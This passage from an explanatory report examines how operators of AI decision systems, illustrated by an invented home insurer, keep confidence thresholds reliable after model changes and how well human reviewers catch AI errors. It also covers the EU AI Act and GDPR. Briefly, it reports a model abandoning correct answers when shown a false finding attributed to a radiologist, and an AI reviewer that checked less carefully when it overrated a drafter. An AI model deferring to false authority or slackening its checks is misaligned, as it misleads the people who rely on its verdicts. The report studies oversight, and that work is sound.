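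With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the failures in that repeat fell to between 2% and 7%. Group thresholds also pass fewer cases, however, which could itself reduce failures. To separate the two effects, Salem and colleagues compared their full method, which certifies thresholds group by group, with a single threshold strict enough to give the same coverage. On the shifted mix, the worst group's risk exceeded the budget in 1.0% of trials for Qwen and 1.4% for Llama under both methods. Group thresholds did somewhat better only for Gemma, at 5.4% against 8.6%.

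Most of the protection therefore came from automating less. Group thresholds still have a practical advantage, since the single threshold in this comparison was set to match the group method's coverage. An operator using only a single threshold would need another way to decide how strict to make it.

A threshold can also become far too strict. When Salem and colleagues fitted one on hard questions and applied it to easy ones, it rejected all of them, whereas a threshold fitted on easy questions accepted them all at a risk of 0.8%. When they instead fitted a threshold on easy questions and applied it to hard ones, using another model's scores to define difficulty, Qwen's risk was 23.3%.

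The wording and layout of cases can matter as much to a threshold as their difficulty. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail that raises an alarm when an AI agent's reply looks too much like text the agent has retrieved. For each of two models, Xiao set the alarm threshold so that none of 192 legitimate replies triggered it. With the guardrail and thresholds unchanged, 192 new legitimate replies to differently worded requests triggered 15 false alarms for one model and 69 for the other.

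The retrieved records also had a new format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the format. The original 192 replies came from only 24 request templates, which made them weaker evidence than 192 unrelated replies. An insurer could repeat this mistake by fitting its threshold on claims from one online form and then introducing a different one.

### A new version of the model that gives the score

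Some operators use a second model, often called a judge, to score the first model's answers. Replacing the judge can make the threshold unreliable even if the model that decides the claims stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of several judges the same research proposals and instructions. They distinguish three kinds of change, each of which needs a different repair.

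| Change in the scores | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| They move up or down, in much the same order | Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5 on average | Adjust the scores or the threshold |
| Their order changes | Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher, and many pairs changed places | Score the cases again with the new version, or keep the old one |
| They bunch together | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score | Don't use the new version |

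A threshold is of little use with the Mistral scores because nearly all of them are the same. It would send nearly every case to review if set above that common value and let nearly every case through otherwise. The fault was hard to notice from the text because the model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. It also depended on the task and the wording of the instructions, since the same version scored computer code without bunching and a paraphrase restored part of the spread.

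A milder shift can still change many decisions. Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and kept a pass mark of 6. GPT-5.5 generally gave lower scores, and the decision changed for 32.7% of 220 proposals. Using 48 other proposals to correct for the difference in scores reduced the disagreement to 19.1%. Some of the remaining disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-5.5 did not rank the proposals identically when it scored them twice. The study measured whether the versions agreed, so a changed decision was not necessarily a worse one.

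Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on cases of known quality before using it. In their data, about 24 cases were enough for judges that still worked, provided the set included both sound and flawed cases. But a small test can understate a shift. On the 48 proposals, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had disagreed about only 12.5% of decisions. Zhang and Yang also set the test's limits after seeing some of their results. They then tried it on two new pairs of judges, but both needed only a score adjustment, so there is no independent confirmation that the test can recognise the more serious faults.

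### How many fresh labels does recalibration need?

Recalibration means fitting the scores or the threshold again on fresh labelled cases. Correcting the scores usually takes fewer labels than certifying a threshold.

A common way to correct scores is temperature scaling, which adjusts how sharply the probabilities favour one option:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the original probability of option i, and the operator chooses the T that best fits the labelled cases. This T is separate from the temperature setting used when a model generates text. A value above 1 lowers confidence, a value below 1 raises it, and the preferred option stays the same. If the insurer's model gives "refuse" 0.94 and "pay" 0.06, T = 2 changes the confidence in the refusal to

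√0.94 / (√0.94 + √0.06) ≈ 0.80

The burst-pipe refusal would then fall below the threshold of 0.90 and go to a handler.

Khan and Misri tested Laya, a small model that picks an option from a list, and fitted a separate T for each type of question. The average calibration error fell from 0.143 to 0.089 with only 10 labelled questions per type, and only slightly further, to 0.078, with 320. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, had a lower error from about 40 questions per type upwards and reached 0.046 with 320.

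The correction helps less on new cases. When Khan and Misri fitted T on six sets of questions and tested it on a seventh, the average error fell only to 0.099. The correction helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when they mixed all the questions at random, but only 21 when they held out a whole set. A correction fitted on normal text achieved only 63% of the possible improvement on the same text in capital letters. Khan and Misri recommend refitting whenever the source of the inputs changes.

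Better scores don't guarantee that a threshold will meet its budget, as the missed 10% target in Khan and Misri's tests showed. The operator still has to certify the threshold with labels it didn't use to correct the scores.

Salem and colleagues measured how coverage grows with fresh labels when Llama moves from a broad set of academic questions to the school science questions. The old threshold passed 28.8% of the new questions. Thresholds fitted only on fresh labels gave these results:

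| Fresh labels | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 27.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% |
| 250 | 68.2% |
| 500 | 70.4% |

With 25 labels, the method could not certify anything, because a 10% error budget needs at least 29 passing cases even if none is wrong. Most of the benefit came with the first 250 labels. Adding the old labels to 500 fresh ones cut coverage to 41.7%, because the old questions were harder and made the threshold too strict. Easier old questions could have made it too loose, which is more dangerous.

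A 10% budget would be generous for an insurer. To recertify a 4% budget after a change, it would need about another week of fully labelled claims, even if the new system is as good as the old one.

The kind of mistake in the labels matters too. When Salem and colleagues switched labels at random, the method became more cautious. Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6% with 5% of labels switched, and to 8.5% with 10%. Handlers who label claims after reading the model's answer may instead accept wrong answers as right, which is more dangerous because it makes the measured risk too low and the threshold too loose. Handlers should therefore label claims from the documents, without seeing the model's verdict.

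Refitting the threshold can also control risk when a provider lowers a model's numerical precision. Salem and colleagues kept the average risk below 10% in all three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, though Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% at 16 bits to 75.6% at 4. They refitted the threshold at each precision, so the result doesn't show that a threshold fitted at one precision would work at another.

### What should happen until the labels arrive?

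The safest default is to send every case to a person until the new version has its own threshold. Khan and Misri's code applies a version of this rule by withholding any answer to a type of question that has no threshold. The insurer could extend the rule by storing each threshold with the exact prompt and model version it belongs to. If either changed, the software would find no matching threshold and put the claims in the handlers' queue.

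Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives similar advice for AI systems that write software. A record of good results applies to one combination of model version, prompts and surrounding software, and may no longer hold if any of them changes. Jarmak recommends extending a system's authority one type of action at a time, with a separate record for each. Jarmak presents this as design advice and does not measure how many errors it prevents.

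At €8 a claim, reviewing all 1,000 claims for a week costs the insurer €8,000 instead of the usual €1,600. But if selective risk rose to 20%, as it did for Qwen, 160 of the 800 automatic decisions would be wrong, costing €64,000 at €400 each. Full review also produces the labels needed to set the new threshold, as long as the handlers decide without seeing the model's verdict.

If the handlers can review only 200 claims a week, a full review would take five weeks and delay many customers. For a planned change, the insurer can keep acting on the old version's results while it runs the new version on the same claims. Handlers then label a random sample, and the insurer switches only when the new threshold has passed its test. This works only while incoming claims resemble those used to certify the old threshold and the provider still offers the old version.

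Automatic handling can then return in stages. The insurer might begin with small payments, where a mistake costs little, and add refusals once it has enough labels for them. It should keep checking a random sample of the claims that pass, because the effects of a silent update or a hailstorm could go unnoticed while the software keeps using the old threshold.

A harmless edit, like the formal wording for Qwen, also has to go through this process, because the operator can't tell that it is harmless without the labels. The insurer can save up small prompt edits and release them together, so that five edits need one round of labels instead of five.

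## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers correct some of a model's wrong answers and accept others, including some they would have got right on their own. In the invented example of the home insurer, handlers corrected 40 of the 60 wrong answers in their queue, a catch rate of 67%. A real insurer would have to measure its own rate. Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where several studies found that wrong advice led doctors to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

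### Two kinds of error

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes for clinical work. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them to. A handler who confirms the burst-pipe refusal with the plumber's report open on the screen makes a commission error. The handler makes an omission error by paying the full invoice when it also bills for an unrelated bathroom repair that the model's summary doesn't mention.

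The best-known study of commission errors used a simulated image AI, not a language model. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results.

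| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns includes any help they got from correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm done by incorrect ones. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would be far worse than those in clinical use.

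Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing prompt can mislead readers as much as a wrong one.

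The most skilled reviewers may not be the safest. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided cancer detection. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best.

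### Physicians with a language model's advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

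The published counts are detailed enough to separate the cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong.

| Model's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

The model was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. Before they saw the model's advice, they had been right in 48 (52%). The advice therefore made them less accurate in the cases where a reviewer is most needed.

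When the model was right, its advice raised the physicians' accuracy from 73% to 90%. They still gave a wrong final answer in 67 of those 644 decisions, a harmful reversal rate of 10%. The model alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, more often than the physicians who had its help. If these two rates held at every level of confidence, such a review would lower accuracy for any answer more than about 76% likely to be right.

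The study used multiple-choice exam questions, and the physicians had agreed not to look anything up. A claims handler can check the claim file, which should make errors easier to catch.

Chanda and colleagues focus on the 48 decisions in which a physician started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). When they judged that at least one citation supported the wrong advice, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that none did.

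The 95% confidence interval for the 8 of 23 is wide, from 17% to 53%, because there were so few cases. The researchers also did not randomly assign supportive citations. Each physician decided whether a passage supported the advice, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support in it. The study therefore shows that physicians deferred more often when they thought a citation supported the advice, but it doesn't prove that the citations caused them to defer.

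*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomized trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in it had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

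Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so the faulty-advice group's average includes people who may never have seen the faulty advice.

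The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. Other evidence suggests it is. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cite a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below its level without AI. The effect may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert.

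People can also reject good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### A hospital trial without signs of copying

A much larger trial in two Chinese hospitals found no sign that specialists simply adopted a chatbot's suggestions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed patients before their appointment and sent the specialist a report containing a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own than when they hadn't used it.

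To look for copying, Tao and colleagues tested whether software could tell from a specialist's notes if the specialist had received a chatbot report. The software did little better than chance. Notes by specialists who received a report also did not differ significantly from the others in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly copy the reports.

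The trial is weaker evidence about whether doctors catch errors. The researchers planted no wrong advice, and if most reports were right, a specialist who copied the diagnosis and one who reached it independently would write similar notes. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, which is probably too little time to verify it, though they could question the patient afterwards. The trial suggests that a chatbot's report need not change how doctors practise, which is compatible with the Pakistani trial's evidence of what can happen when the advice is wrong.

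### What lowers the catch rate?

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search artificial images for tools, a task somewhat like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a claim is a different task, but a handler who has just approved 50 correct drafts also has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

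A threshold helps with this because it concentrates errors in the review queue. In the insurer's ordinary week, 30% of the reviewed claims contain a wrong answer, compared with 8% of all claims. If the insurer raised the threshold until every claim went to the handlers, the handlers would see mostly correct drafts and might catch a smaller share of the errors. Better models also make errors rarer. The experiments on wrong advice used high error rates, 30% in the mammography study and 50% for the misled group in Pakistan, so reviewers in ordinary work may be less alert than the participants.

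Reviewers' habits also change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this. They divide the total effect of assistance into two parts:

τ = δ + Δ

Here δ is the immediate effect of using the system for the first time, and Δ is the habituation effect, the further change from having used it before. Suppose the model's drafts raise a new handler's accuracy by 6 percentage points, but after three months of mostly correct drafts the handler checks less and accuracy falls by 8 points. The total effect is then −2 points, although a one-day trial would have shown a gain of 6. Habituation can also raise accuracy if handlers learn where the model tends to fail.

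To measure both parts, Wang and Baiocchi propose staggering when people get the system and when it is withdrawn, since withdrawing it shows whether they have lost skill. Sánchez cites a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

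A heavier workload leaves less time for each check. A handler who spends ten minutes on each of 200 claims needs about 33 hours. After the hailstorm, the queue contains 350 claims, so the handler has less than six minutes for each in the same hours. The easiest way to save time is to read the model's summary instead of the file.

Checking an AI system's output can take a lot of work. Opening the plumber's report to check "slow leak" takes a minute, but checking that no clause in the policy covers the damage might take half an hour. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI helps with screening images, where a doctor can look at the marked spot, but did not clearly help with complex diagnoses, where checking the answer takes nearly as much work as finding it. This explanation is untested.

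Fluent text may add to the problem, because a well-written reason can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. An insurer could test it by giving handlers the same wrong verdict with a well-written reason, a badly written one, or none.

### Code review under a doubled workload

Software companies keep detailed records of code review, which show how review changes when AI increases the volume of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as in early 2025.

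The number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each roughly doubled. The company dealt with this mainly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A good change needs no comment, so some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

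Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues also found that within 7 or 14 days of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality and suggests that an organisation can review less without immediate damage if the work is good enough or other checks catch the faults.

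The data on reversed changes don't show that reviewers caught errors as well as before. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and He and colleagues point out that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems don't lead to a reversal. Errors are also harder to notice in insurance than in software. Faulty code may fail a test or crash in use, but a wrongly refused claim looks the same as a rightly refused one unless the customer objects.

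Data from other organisations also show less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

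### Which remedies help?

Reviewers are often advised to decide before they see the advice, but this doesn't prevent them from deferring to it if they can still change their answers. Liu and colleagues describe a teaching framework in which trainee doctors must explain their own reasoning first. In Chanda and colleagues' study, every physician answered first, but they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

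It does create a record of disagreement, which software can act on. If software had sent a case to another expert whenever the physician's first answer differed from the model's, it would have flagged at least 48 of the model's 92 errors, compared with the 31 that the physicians corrected themselves. It would also have flagged 171 right answers, so at least 30% of all decisions would have needed another expert. That expert would have to be good at recognising the model's errors among flagged answers that were mostly right.

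Late advice may also be less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped doctors much more before they formed a hypothesis than afterwards. An insurer might therefore have reviewers decide independently only on refusals and large claims.

Showing sources helps when the sources are good. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most physicians saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others. Support was a useful sign of accuracy, but it made the wrong answers that had it harder for physicians to reject. They suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves an answer or only concerns the same subject. For the burst-pipe claim, the software could display the plumber's sentence about the joint beside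 the words "slow leak", rather than link to the whole report and leave the handler to find the contradiction.

The format of an AI's explanation also affects how often reviewers catch its errors. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. When the advice was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave the model's top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the model's wrong diagnosis in about 30%.

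Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases, just as rarely as those who saw the model's reasoning. It is therefore safer to conclude that the list did harm than that seeing the reasoning helped people catch errors. The group that saw the reasoning was still the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI, partly because the model itself made fewer errors when it reasoned step by step. The cases the model got wrong also differed between formats, which makes the comparison less exact.

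There is stronger evidence for warnings tied to a particular answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

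The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one worked. If the three models share the first model's mistake, a green light on a wrong answer could mislead a reviewer, just as a citation that appears to support it can. Training alone isn't enough, since all the physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained. But that trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that training is useless.

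An insurer can measure the catch rate directly by adding claims with known wrong drafts to the queue and making sure that no decision on them reaches a customer. If handlers correct 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, because the measured rate will be too high if they are easier to spot. Planting errors should also keep handlers alert by making mistakes less rare, but the medical trials used planted errors only to measure deference and did not test whether regular planting improves review.

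A second handler should catch some of the errors the first one misses. If two handlers each catch 60% of errors independently, and the insurer investigates whenever either one objects, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and catch 84%. If both read the same persuasive summary, they may miss the same errors, and the second handler could add almost nothing. The second handler should therefore not see the summary or the first handler's decision.

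In breast screening, AI can take over part of a second reader's work. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with 44% less reading work and no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. Showing this required a large trial of one system on a narrow task, so the result doesn't justify replacing a second claims handler with a language model.

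A second model can also defer. In a pilot on 20 medical images, Roy and colleagues let AI models answer a yes-or-no question and then gave them a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding appeared as a quotation from a radiologist, but in 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The two versions differed in more than their source, and the sample was tiny. Still, an insurer that uses a model to check handlers' decisions should probably keep the handlers' notes out of its prompt.

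Limits on queue length address workload directly, though none of these studies tested one. In the records from He and colleagues, where there was no limit, extra work led to silent approvals. If the insurer sets a minimum of ten minutes per claim, the 150 extra claims after the hailstorm need 25 more hours of work. It can borrow staff, pay small claims without review, or tell customers they will have to wait. Delay also harms someone whose kitchen has no floor, so the limit is useful only if the insurer has planned for the extra claims.

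### What does European law require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

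The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, decisions about eligibility for public benefits, and some uses by courts. It does not include handling home insurance claims. Under the original timetable, Article 14 would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

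Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 and also covers the home insurer. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

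The automatic refusal of the burst-pipe claim probably falls under Article 22. If the insurer relies on the contract exception, it can send the letter without prior review, but the customer can then demand that a person reconsider the refusal. That review has an advantage over the handlers' ordinary queue because the customer can point to the plumber's report, but it helps only customers who object.

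Adding a handler who approves every draft may not avoid Article 22. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Courts might treat a model's verdict the same way if handlers almost always confirm it.

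Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An insurer could train its handlers, give them full authority to overrule the model and warn them about automation bias, and still find that they correct only a third of the model's errors.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that most people cannot perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies do harm by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when it fails. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan.

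Green wrote about governments, before organisations widely used language models, but the 34% catch rate among Chanda and colleagues' physicians fits the argument. The strongest counterargument is that oversight can be improved, as the traffic-light trial suggests, and that customers are better off with a reviewer to appeal to. But the insurer would still need evidence, so before citing its handlers as a safeguard, it could plant errors in their queue for a few weeks and publish the share they catch.

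## How many wrong decisions get through the whole system?

A wrong decision can take effect in three ways. A wrong answer can score above the threshold, a reviewer can accept a wrong answer, or a reviewer can change a right answer to a wrong one (a harmful reversal). Among N cases, the total is

wrong decisions = N · [c · r + (1 − c) · (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)h)]

Here c is coverage, r is selective risk, q is the share of reviewed answers that are wrong, d is the catch rate and h is the rate of harmful reversals.

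### A worked example

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a larger insurer handles 10,000 claims a month. The threshold lets 8,500 claims through without review, and 2% of those answers are wrong. Handlers review the other 1,500, of which 450 have wrong answers. They catch 65% of the wrong answers and reverse 3% of the 1,050 right ones. The insurer then edits its prompt, which triples the error rate above the threshold but leaves coverage and the review queue unchanged.

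| Wrong decisions | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 170 | 510 |
| Wrong answers that handlers accept | 158 | 158 |
| Right answers that handlers reverse | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 360 | 700 |

The share of claims decided wrongly rises from 3.6% to 7.0%. The handlers would not notice the increase, because all the new errors are in claims they never see.

After the edit, raising the reviewers' catch rate from 65% to 90% would prevent about 113 errors, and even perfect handlers would prevent only 190. Bringing the error rate above the threshold back to 2% at the same coverage would prevent 340. Better review was the more promising repair before the edit, when a 90% catch rate would have prevented 113 errors and halving the automatic error rate would have prevented 85.

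The insurer may be able to avoid all 340 extra errors by undoing the edit. Recalibration usually prevents fewer because it lowers coverage. Suppose the insurer has to raise the threshold until only 7,000 claims pass to bring the error rate back to 2%. That leaves 140 automatic errors and sends 1,500 more claims to the handlers, 370 of them with wrong answers. At the same catch and reversal rates, the handlers now accept 287 wrong answers and reverse 65 right ones. The total is about 490 errors, about 210 fewer than without recalibration, but the number of reviews doubles. At the earlier prices of €8 a review and €400 an error, recalibration is still worthwhile, since €12,000 of extra reviews avoids losses of more than €80,000.

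### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Chatrath and colleagues' comparison of two clinical-audit systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, rests on a similar calculation. The systems were nearly equal in accuracy, but to reach the same reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less because its stated confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601 for GPT-5.4. The published reliability estimates imply that about 16% of Sonnet 5's automatic verdicts were wrong, compared with 22% of GPT-5.4's.

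Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. Nobody reviewed the cases below the threshold. The researchers instead assumed that 90% of them would end up right, a little above the 87% for the invented insurer's queue. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if only 68% of them ended up right, but GPT-5.4 would need about 81%. Across all 16 systems and a range of targets, lowering the assumption from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review from 53% to 76%.

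One system, GLM-5.2, failed the test even when reviewers were assumed to be perfect. Its threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to review, and the rest contained too many errors for it to pass. The insurer has the same problem after its prompt edit.

### What does a random audit reveal?

To learn about errors above the threshold, the insurer has to check some of the claims that would otherwise go unreviewed. A random audit of 5% of the 8,500 automatic decisions would cover 425. If the auditors catch every error, they would find about 26 after the edit, compared with about 9 at the old error rate.

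That difference is too large to be due to chance. At a 2% error rate, an audit of this size would find 16 or more errors only about 1% of the time. At 6%, it would do so about 98% of the time, so 16 errors would be a reasonable alarm level. An alarm after one week would be less reliable. The auditors would have checked about 106 claims and would expect about 2 errors at the 2% rate and 6 at the 6% rate. At the 6% rate, an alarm set at 6 errors would go off only about 60% of the time.

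The audit itself corrects only 26 of the 510 errors (5%). Its main use is to show that the insurer needs to act. At €8 a claim, it costs €3,400 a month.

Auditors can also miss errors. If they catch 65%, they will find about 17 of the 26, and the monthly alarm will go off only about 60% of the time. They may miss more if they see the model's verdict first. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* compared auditors' scoring of clinical notes before and after they began to see a language model's recommendations. Overall pass rates rose modestly, but scores on several items shifted substantially, and on those items the auditors agreed closely with the model. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the recommendations caused the shift, or that the new scores were worse.

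An auditor who expects good work may also check it less carefully. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer that overrated the drafter let more errors through because it checked less. The experiment used only one model as the reviewer, so it is weak evidence about people. According to the paper, an operator should have the same kind of evidence before dropping review of a type of work as before certifying a threshold. At a 2% limit, that means about 150 audits without an error.

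An audit's average can hide types of case that the system often gets wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that extracts facts such as housing problems and substance use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An adaptive auditor, which used earlier results to choose what to check next, increasingly concentrated on the weak categories. An insurer could run such an audit alongside the random audit. It should still estimate its overall error rate from the random sample, because the adaptive audit over-represents errors by design.

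Audits can also uncover faults that nobody thought to test for. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a group of 510 answers with an average confidence of 92%, of which only 6 were right. Nearly all of the 510 were about 1,024 tokens long, which suggests that a length limit had cut them off. An operator who knows this can add a rule that sends answers of that length to a person, whatever their confidence score.

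### When people and models fail on the same cases

The formula's total is accurate only if the rates in it are. An insurer might know that its handlers decide 90% of ordinary claims correctly on their own, and assume that they will also catch 90% of the model's errors. It would then estimate the original total at about 250 instead of 360. That assumption is wrong if the claims that the model gets wrong are also harder for people. If a plumber's report is so vague that the model mistakes a burst for a slow leak, a handler may well make the same mistake.

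*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates the effect with an invented audit of 1,000 medical cases. The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5%, compared with about 0.7% (0.095 × 0.075) if their errors were independent. The clinicians are therefore wrong on a fifth of the cases that the model gets wrong, about twice their usual error rate, even before they see its advice.

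Measured errors overlap too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared groups of three human raters, who were right 62.5% of the time, with a model that was right 65.3% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 13% of the items. The actual figure was 21% to 22% for the study's human-model pairs and 25% for two models, Sonnet and Gemini.

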